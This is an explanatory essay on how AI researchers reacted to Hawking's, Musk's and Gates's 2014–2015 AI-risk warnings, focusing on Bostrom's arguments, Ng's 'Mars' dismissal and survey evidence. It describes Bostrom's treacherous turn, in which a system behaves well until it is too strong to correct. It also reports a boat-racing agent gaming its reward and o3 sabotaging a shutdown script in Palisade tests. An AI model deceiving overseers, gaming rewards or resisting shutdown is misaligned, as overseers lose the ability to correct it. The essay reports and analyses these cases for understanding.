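# Machine learning researchers' response to billionaires' warnings about AI, 2015–2017

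## The warnings of 2014–2015 and the field that heard them

Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Tesla and SpaceX head Elon Musk, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates each warned publicly that artificial intelligence might one day endanger humanity. Musk and Gates were billionaires; Hawking was not, though the press usually listed him with them. None of the three worked in AI research, and over the next few years several prominent AI researchers and technology executives dismissed the warnings as premature or harmful. People still disagree about whether the episode put practitioners (those who research or build AI systems) off the subject, made little difference to their opinions, or helped win them over.

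In this dispute, "AI risk" means the possibility that AI systems more capable than people escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Lost jobs and autonomous weapons are separate worries, though the warnings and press coverage of 2014 often conflated all three.

### The argument behind the warnings

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest statement of the case in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in July 2014. He defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Much of the book's argument depends on two claims he had already set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

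Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, places almost no limit on what a system's final goal can be. A machine could plan brilliantly and aim only to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom adds that a simple goal like this would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

The other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A machine can't calculate more digits once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if its designers never made it value its own survival. For the same reason, it would try to keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources.

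Together, the claims describe a disaster that needs no malice. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". While the system is weak, the best it can do is give helpful answers and earn money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more completely. It implants them if it is already too strong to stop, and otherwise may go on behaving well until it is. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The idea is especially awkward for engineers because it means that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about a stronger version of the same system.

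The story also depends on the system becoming strong enough to resist correction, and for this Bostrom relies on an intelligence explosion. In his model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Past some crossover point, the system supplies most of that effort itself, and growth could become very fast.

Critics have objected most to this step. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review, collected several of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is only a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when more money goes into them. Yoshua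 Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that AI research might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which would leave computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge. These objections concern how fast and how far a system could pull ahead, not whether a very powerful system with a badly specified goal would be dangerous.

The argument also doesn't require that such a system is coming soon. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made this point in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work to start early because they thought the safety problem might take several decades of work, as climate change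 has. Muehlhauser also granted that the problem might look less daunting after more research.

### The warnings in order

An AI researcher co-signed the first of the famous warnings, an opinion piece that The Independent published on 1 May 2014 as *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. The piece used *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, as its starting point. The headline named only Hawking, but the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek also signed the piece, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook.

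"Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history," the four wrote, and then added that it might be the last one too, unless people learned to avoid the risks. In the short term, they argued, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared the state of preparation to receiving a message that aliens will land in a few decades and replying that the lights will be on. What they asked for was modest: more research. They listed four small institutes that were already doing some, and three of the signatories had a tie to one of them, since, as Moss (2014) noted in a Cambridge announcement, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. (An existential risk is one that threatens the survival of humanity.)

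Musk's first widely noticed contribution was a tweet on 3 August 2014 that recommended Bostrom's book and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Users shared or favourited it thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk: Artificial intelligence 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'*. A second tweet the same day read "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) gave a fair account of Bostrom's reasoning, but it ended with Roko's basilisk, an internet thought experiment in which a future AI tortures simulated copies of the people who failed to help create it, so many readers encountered serious argument and lurid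 speculation together.

On 24 October 2014, according to Silicon Republic, an audience member at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* printed his answer. Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. He then used the phrase that stuck: "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out.

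The image captures Bostrom's point about misplaced confidence in control, but a demon is malevolent, and the sponsor example is meant to show that nothing in the machine has to be. The Daily Dot ended with a joke about going into the woods to contact Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

Hawking's best-known warning about AI was also a reply to a question, this time about the new system he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he told the BBC, in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2 December 2014). He thought full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The article also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected humans to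 stay in charge "for a decently long time" but conceded that nobody could know what a machine smarter than people would do.

Gates gave his warning last, on 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. By then a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter on AI research, and Musk had pledged $10 million for safety work. A user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. He answered, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," as quoted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be a good thing, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned".

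Some of those people worked at Microsoft, the company Gates had founded. The Week's *Bill Gates: Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans* pointed out that days earlier Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research arm, had said he fundamentally did not believe AI posed any great risk.

### Machine learning around 2015

Machine learning was booming when these warnings came. It is the branch of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The boom came from deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple units. A training procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the network's outputs match the examples. In 2012 a network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began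 to hire deep learning specialists. Hinton went to Google part-time, Yann LeCun to Facebook and Andrew Ng to the Chinese search company Baidu, while Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal. In August 2014 Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* reported that Google had bought the London company DeepMind and set up a board to review AI safety and ethics, and that deep learning had quickly spread to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter.

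By early 2015 these networks could label photographs, transcribe speech and, in DeepMind's case, learn to play dozens of old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Engineers typically trained a separate network for each task, often on very large sets of labelled examples. The networks could not hold a sensible conversation or carry out a plan in an unfamiliar setting. Design News (2015) reported that Gates told his Reddit audience that vision, speech understanding and translation would be "very good" within ten years, suggesting that even these strong areas still needed work. People who dealt with the failures of such systems every day had an obvious reason to think superintelligence was remote.

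That reason does not rebut Bostrom's argument, as Brundage complained in his review. Numerous opinion pieces had tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing the limits of current AI, but the claim was that safety research should begin decades before highly intelligent systems exist.

Older researchers had another reason for caution because they remembered how earlier excitement had ended. AI has been through at least two "winters", periods when funding and interest fell after the field failed to meet expectations. One came in the 1970s, when British and American government funders lost patience with the field's promises. Another began in the late 1980s, after the market collapsed for expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had also worked through a separate period when neural networks had little support.

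A warning that AI may become dangerous is also a forecast that AI will become powerful. If the public believes the forecast and progress falls short, researchers lose funding and credibility, as they did in the AI winters. Someone who remembered that history could be uncomfortable with Musk's talk of "summoning the demon" without having any view on the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom half expected this reception. In the excerpt from his book, he lists the obstacles a future "Cassandra" would face, including a record of alarmists who had been proved wrong and prestigious scientists who had built careers on the technology.

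Public interest in AI was also already rising before the warnings. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage. (Horvitz is the same Microsoft researcher who had played down the risk.) They write that interest in AI has "waxed and waned" since the field began in 1956 and rose sharply from 2009, five years before Hawking's or Musk's warnings made headlines. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years.

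### What set off the public alarm

The most direct evidence of the celebrities' role in this comes from Twitter. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study when and why the public began to connect AI with risk. They used a framework from the 1980s called the social amplification of risk, which describes how the media, institutions and individuals increase or reduce the perceived danger of something as they pass on information about it. The process often starts with an accident, as it did for nuclear power with the Fukushima meltdown.

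Neri and Cozman found that the risk people associated with AI was mostly existential risk, that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, and that it came from experts taking public positions. No AI accident had prompted it. The timing fits, since Musk's demon remark and Hawking's BBC interview both date from that quarter. The word "experts" needs care, because the two most famous people to speak up in those months were a physicist and an entrepreneur.

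Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, found more than 2,000 articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and existential risk in a database of English-language news. The main increase began around 2017, and she thought advances in machine learning were a likely cause. Musk's name did appear more often in British newspapers from 2015. So the celebrities probably did make AI risk a popular topic on social media, but something else may have done more to keep it in the news. Neither study measured what practitioners thought.

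### Acceptance, and what would have happened anyway

Whether warnings from famous people raised or lowered acceptance of AI risk among practitioners depends first on what acceptance means. It could mean thinking the risk plausible, thinking it worth working on now, or being willing to say so in public. A researcher can find the risk plausible but see no use in working on it yet, because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like, or think it well worth working on but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish to colleagues. The same event could increase one kind of acceptance and reduce another. For example, Musk's money could pay for research while his talk of "summoning the demon" made the subject embarrassing to bring up at a conference.

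Any claim about how the warnings affected practitioners' views depends on how those views would have developed if Hawking, Musk and Gates had said nothing. Bostrom's book would still have come out, Russell would presumably still have argued his case, and deep learning would have kept improving. If concern rose after 2014, that alone doesn't show that the celebrities caused it, and a researcher who mocked Musk might have mocked Bostrom just as readily.

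Measuring such an effect requires at least asking the same people the same questions before and after they hear the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports one such measurement, from a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where 89 people completed identical surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The audience chose to attend, and a single evening is very different from years of headlines, but the split is a reason not to infer practitioners' reactions from the public's.

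A 2014 version of the survey would have needed to question AI researchers and separate their reaction to the speaker from their reaction to the argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were also the least familiar with basic concepts of AI safety. Researchers who had never encountered those concepts in 2015 might have dismissed the argument even if they had nothing against billionaires.

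## Andrew Ng and the argument that the danger is too distant to work on

Andrew Ng made the best-known dismissal of the warnings when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng had taught machine learning at Stanford, founded the Google Brain project and co-founded the online education company Coursera before becoming Baidu's chief scientist in 2014. He repeated the comparison for at least two years, and his claim changed with the wording.

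### From Mars to Alpha Centauri

Ng called fears of "evil killer robots" overblown in Garling's interview *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, published by the online magazine Backchannel on 2 February 2015. He wrote that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. He thought the talk of robots distracted people from technology's effect on workers, such as the 3.5 million American truck drivers whose jobs self-driving cars might affect.

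Ng brought up Mars later that month in an interview with the news site Fusion. The text is now on Jezebel as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub (2015) linked to it on 27 February. The interviewer presented Ng as an answer to Musk and Hawking, though Ng did not attack them. He said he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he said, people might be dying of pollution in Martian cities, and then it would be a pressing issue, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds of years or in thousands, but that he didn't know.

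In March he gave a keynote at Nvidia's annual conference for developers. According to the description printed by insideHPC (2015) and JetsonHacks (2015), the talk would "separate hype from reality" about a technology that people had linked to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots". The Register put the Mars comparison in the headline of its report on the talk. In November, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, gave the comparison as an example of how people in the field talked and attributed it only to "another leading researcher".

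In December 2015, at NIPS, then the largest machine learning conference, Ng now compared worrying about AI's dangers to worrying about "overpopulation on Alpha Centauri", Krakovna (2015) reported in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. In the same discussion he endorsed research on long-term AI safety, saying that it wasn't his cup of tea but that someone should be working on it.

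Ng dismissed the danger more firmly in one 2016 statement than in another. Answering the question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* on Quora, he wrote, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He added that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". But at a San Francisco conference that March, he granted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this," though he didn't want to sit on one himself.

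*AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted a still stronger wording from Ng, who said of killer robots that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". This goes beyond the claim that work today would be unproductive by also predicting that the warning signs will come early enough.

Ng never called dangerous AI impossible. Some of his colleagues came closer to doing so in a 2016 report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, which said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Users of LessWrong, a discussion site where many people take AI risk seriously, noticed the limits of Ng's claim in a 2015 thread, OphilaDros's *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"). The title originally accused Ng of "dissing" the concerns, but OphilaDros changed it after other users objected. One of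 them pointed out that Ng disputed that the danger was near and that there was any useful work to do on it, but had not obviously taken a position on whether a very intelligent machine could have harmful goals. Another still thought the remark would do some damage by nudging the subject back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about".

### The argument in premises

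Put together from these statements, the argument has three premises:

1. Dangerous AI is at least many decades away, and perhaps centuries.
2. Nobody can do useful work on the problem now.
3. Effort spent on it comes at the expense of problems that AI is already causing or soon will.

Therefore researchers and governments should leave it alone for the time being.

Distance alone does not make a danger impossible to work on, since people plant forests and bury nuclear waste with the next century or much later in mind. In the Fusion interview, Ng says evil AI is "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". On this account, distance matters because nobody can see the danger clearly enough to prepare for it. A critic can therefore dispute how distant the danger is, or accept that it is distant and deny that this makes preparation useless.

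### How far away?

Ng based his view that the danger was distant on the technology he worked with. In *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), he said that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not. He called this "such a narrow form of learning" and said researchers had not found the right ideas for the other kinds. He told Fusion that translation programs had been trained on practically every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people did. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

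That described 2015 well. But predicting "hundreds of years" also requires knowing how long the missing ideas will take, and Ng said repeatedly that nobody knew. On Quora, he wrote of the next breakthrough, "None of us can predict when there will be one." At NIPS he said that even superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, could not see five years ahead, and that longer predictions were therefore useless. According to Krakovna, Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, answered that someone with no idea what happens after five years can't rule out general AI in twenty. Shanahan was right, because ignorance about dates undermines confident predictions of centuries as much as those of decades.

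Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the Independent article with Hawking, made a similar point with a story from physics. He told it first in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) and again with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split others.

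The story is a counterexample to the idea that leading experts would know if a breakthrough were close. It is only one case, though, and Russell picked it because of how it turned out. AI experts have also made the opposite error. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a person could. Szilard's idea also took time to become a technology, though far less than "hundreds of years". Physicists did not discover that uranium splits until the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945, twelve years after his idea.

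The game of Go tested researchers' predictions about their own field. Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a program can't win by calculation alone. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. AlphaGo combined a search through likely moves with neural networks trained partly on games it played against itself. According to Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, top researchers had expected this to take another decade. Two weeks before the announcement Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab, which was building its own Go program, had said that such a machine was unlikely to exist, but AlphaGo had already beaten Fan months earlier. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade.

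AlphaGo weakened the assumption that leading researchers would see a large advance coming. It could only play Go, so it did not show that general intelligence was near.

Ng was too pessimistic about conversation with computers and too optimistic about self-driving cars. In September 2015 he told Fortune that talking to a computer as naturally as to a person was a distant goal. In March 2016, in the San Jose Mercury News' *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016), he named "a meaningful conversation" as something deep learning could not do. He was right at the time, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could hold a long and mostly sensible written conversation. He also said in the Mercury News interview that safe self-driving cars were "very close" to being on the road, if regulations and people's expectations shifted slightly, but the cars took longer than he hoped.

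Ng was better at identifying what would drive AI progress than at predicting its timing. He told Fortune that progress came largely from more computing power and more data, which he called an unpopular opinion among academics. He compared the computers to a rocket's engine and the data to its fuel. On Quora he said he was excited about learning from unlabeled data because there was so much more of it. Engineers later built language models in roughly this way, by training very large networks to predict the next word of ordinary text, though Ng had expected such results to be a long way off.

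Even in 2016, "hundreds of years" was far from the typical view. The philosopher Toby Ord cites in Nautilus a survey from that year in which top AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In Oren Etzioni's survey the same year, about two thirds of respondents chose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, which could mean a few decades or several centuries.

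Forecasts are now much shorter, though they disagree. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts in the spring of 2026 on when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, their median date was 2050. AI agents already finish many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Both estimates put very capable AI much closer than Ng's remark implied, and even 2050 is within the careers of people now entering the field, so it is no reason to put off the work.

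These are all estimates of when machines will be capable, whereas Ng was talking about machines that turn evil. Someone could accept the 2027 date and still think the systems will be safe.

### Whether anyone could usefully start

Russell replies to the Mars comparison by accepting, for the sake of argument, that the danger is far off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he writes that when to start on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work.

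Russell also thinks overpopulation on Mars is the wrong comparison. Worrying about it sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending heavily on making AI more capable. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

The two versions of the Mars story differ in how much warning the colonists get. In Ng's version, they would see overcrowding coming for generations and could respond as it grew, which is what "plenty of time to figure it out" assumes. In the other, colonists who forgot to bring air would find out at once. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is too strong to correct, is a danger of the second kind. Neither analogy can show which kind of danger AI poses, but a researcher who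 finds the treacherous turn implausible has a good reason to prefer Ng's version.

The asteroid example is also weak in that astronomers would know the object's mass and path, so engineers could start working on how to deflect it, whereas safety researchers in 2015 did not know what kind of system they were meant to make safe. LeCun described this uncertainty fairly at NIPS when he compared the road to general AI to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number behind them.

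But at the same event Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, listed several problems that researchers could work on: keeping a system's goals stable, making sure that people can interrupt it, containing it during testing, and turning thought experiments like Bostrom's into precise problems. Legg thought the press exaggerated the danger by making it sound imminent, while researchers gave too little thought to the hard technical questions. His co-founder Demis Hassabis considered Musk's views extreme, but told Metz in 2018 that "the time we have now is valuable" and that researchers should use the calm to prepare.

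One person who thought so was Dario Amodei, who in the spring of 2015 was a research scientist in Ng's own organisation, at Baidu's Silicon Valley lab. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), he was also a scientific adviser to that foundation, which was then investigating machine learning. A year later Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described faults such as harmful side effects and the gaming of a reward in terms that applied to ordinary machine learning systems. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, instead of on a score written in advance. OpenAI later used a version of that method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT.

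So the premise that nobody could do useful work was false within about two years of the Fusion interview. Ng was still partly right. The useful work was on learning systems much like those that already existed, while much of the more abstract theory about idealised superintelligent agents has found little application so far. It was understandable that a researcher in 2015 couldn't see what to do about superintelligence itself.

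Ng may not have held the premise in its strict form. If he thought someone should be working on long-term safety, he can't have thought such work worthless. He consistently held that he did not know how to do it and had better uses for his own time, which nobody needs to refute. When people repeat the Mars remark without the qualification, it becomes advice to everyone else to stay away as well. Ng disagreed about priorities more than about facts, so he also fits awkwardly into *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), which compares scepticism about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and proposes ways to reduce it among researchers.

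### Robots or jobs

Ng raised job losses nearly every time he dismissed fears of killer robots. He told the San Francisco conference in March 2016 that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years", and suggested a basic income or, since the United States might not be ready for that, paying people to study. He was harsher at Stanford a year later, where he said that talk of evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the problem of job displacement and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it (Lynch, 2017). His willingness to raise the problem suggests that he was not just protecting his industry.

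The premise holds, though, only if worry about superintelligence takes something away from worry about jobs. It can't have taken much money, since Musk gave $10 million for safety research and AI earned $8 billion worldwide in 2016, according to a market research estimate that Lynch quotes. The work would also have been done by different people, because retraining truck drivers is a task for governments and colleges, and making a neural network interruptible is one for computer scientists. It could more plausibly have taken attention, since a politician who has read only about killer robots may feel that he has dealt with AI once he has an opinion on them. Ng asserted that this was happening but gave no example of a budget or policy that it had changed.

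### Machines with no will to dominate

Even if powerful AI arrives soon, it might have no reason to harm anyone. LeCun has long argued that the urges to survive and dominate come from evolution, and that machines will not have such drives "unless we build these emotions into them". The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same argument when he accused the pessimists of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Ng's remarks about machines turning evil or becoming sentient fit this argument, since software with neither malice nor consciousness is safe if danger requires one of them.

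Russell replies with Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, arguing that staying switched on serves almost any objective. Being dead is not bad in itself for a machine, he writes, but "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". On this argument, a machine would try to stay on even without malice, consciousness or a built-in drive to survive.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a different objection, that it was incoherent to imagine a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people gave it, yet unable to understand that it was causing them problems. Russell answers that the program may understand this perfectly well and have no reason to care. If its designers left something people value out of the goal, harm to that thing doesn't count against the plan. Becoming more capable wouldn't give the program new goals, just as a self-driving car that becomes a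 better driver doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Russell's reasoning is sound for the machine he describes, one that pursues a fixed objective, plans ahead, and knows enough about the world to include its own off switch in the plan. AlphaGo met only part of that description. It pursued victory with superhuman skill, but it would never have resisted being unplugged because its calculations covered only the board. LeCun made a related argument in a 2019 Facebook debate with Russell, saying that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. The two therefore disagree about how likely engineers are to get the safeguards right.

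There is some evidence on that, but it is mixed. Metz describes an OpenAI program that learned to play a boat-racing video game by trying to maximise its score. It drove in circles, hit walls and rammed other boats, because that earned points. The designers had made an ordinary mistake about what to reward, and the result was harmless. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut them down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged the script so that it could continue. Nobody had set out to give it a survival instinct. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made the sabotage much rarer, but it still happened in a few runs. However, a model that tampers with a script in a test is still far from a machine that people cannot stop. LeCun still rejects the claim that AI poses an existential danger.

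### Ng's case since 2017

Ng now relies less on the argument that the danger is distant. In June 2023, a month after Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and could speak freely about the dangers of AI, Ng publicly asked for someone to explain how AI might cause human extinction, and discussed the question with Hinton. The two agreed that AI scientists should look for a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done. Ng remained unconvinced, and complained in his newsletter, The Batch, that the arguments he heard were vague and amounted to saying that it could happen.

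That autumn he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they wanted regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. In 2024 he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, arguing that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

Ng also ran a small test at the end of 2023. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans were the main cause of them. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never used the command and instead chose options like a publicity campaign about climate change. The result is evidence against the crude fear that a machine will follow any instruction literally, even if that means killing people. It is little evidence about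 Bostrom's treacherous turn, which only a much stronger system could carry out.

At the start of 2026 Ng proposed a new test for artificial general intelligence, in which a machine would have to pass for a skilled professional over several days of work at a computer. He thought the public overestimated how close this was. If a machine passed soon, it would show that he was wrong about the date, but it would not answer his 2023 complaint that nobody had described a convincing route from such a machine to human extinction.

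## Oren Etzioni's survey and the dispute over what experts believed

Ng spoke for himself, but in 2015 journalists often treated him and a few colleagues as the voice of their field. Days after Gates's Reddit session, Popular Science published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). The magazine had asked Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious, a start-up in which Musk had invested to keep an eye on AI, about superintelligence. It concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" did not worry about superintelligence "sneaking up on them, now or in the future". The article ended more mildly than its headline, saying that these researchers saw superintelligence as a low-priority topic and that panic and caution differ only in degree.

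The technology writer Ramez Naam drew the same contrast in May, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He noted that, as far as he knew, Musk, Hawking and Gates had not worked in AI, and he quoted four people who had, including LeCun and Ng. Another of the four, Michael Littman of Brown University, called it unrealistic to predict "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us". Luke Muehlhauser had already rejected that scenario in his World Economic Forum article, writing that the concern was a machine that wipes people out as a side effect, without waking up and wanting to.

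The fourth was Oren Etzioni, a computer science professor at the University of Washington who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle. He made a more careful objection, saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a machine could be very smart without having a will or goals of its own. That is true, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's example of the unlucky sponsor, in which people supply the goal and the machine chooses only the means.

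### Lists of names

Scott Alexander answered Naam within days in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He complained that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics and never mentioned that other researchers disagreed. He listed ten prominent living researchers who did, as well as the late computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The living researchers included Stuart Russell and DeepMind's Shane Legg, along with Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and David McAllester, who had called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

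The list refuted the claim that no real expert was concerned. It was weaker evidence that experts were alarmed, because Alexander included people who expected superhuman AI fairly soon as well as people who thought it dangerous. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Sutton wanted society to prepare, but also thought it inevitable that "conventional humans will be less important".

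Alexander himself doubted that competing lists were the right way to see the dispute. When he read the best-known sceptics at length, he found that LeCun had written that people should "design precautionary measures" even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had told an interviewer that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander concluded that both camps wanted a few bright people to start work and nobody to panic, and that they disagreed mainly about how soon to prepare. He may have understated the gap. He conceded that the camps differed seriously over whether AI might improve too fast for anyone to react, and that he saw little sign that most researchers with opinions understood that possibility.

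He also quoted Russell as saying that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were privately coming to think the issue was serious. Russell named nobody, so the claim is hard to check. If it is right, public quotations understated how many practitioners found the risk plausible, and an anonymous survey would be a better guide.

Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) that quotations can show that many big names are concerned, but not how many big names there are in total or which ones the press leaves out.

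### The survey Bostrom used

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had already sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people, and Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives the full account. Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it existing. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that happening, and within thirty. Last, they asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

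The people they asked came from four quite different groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, many of them doubtful about grand claims for AI;
- participants in two Oxford conferences in 2012 on artificial general intelligence, a small specialty that tries to build human-level AI directly;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
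- the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of "on balance bad" | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
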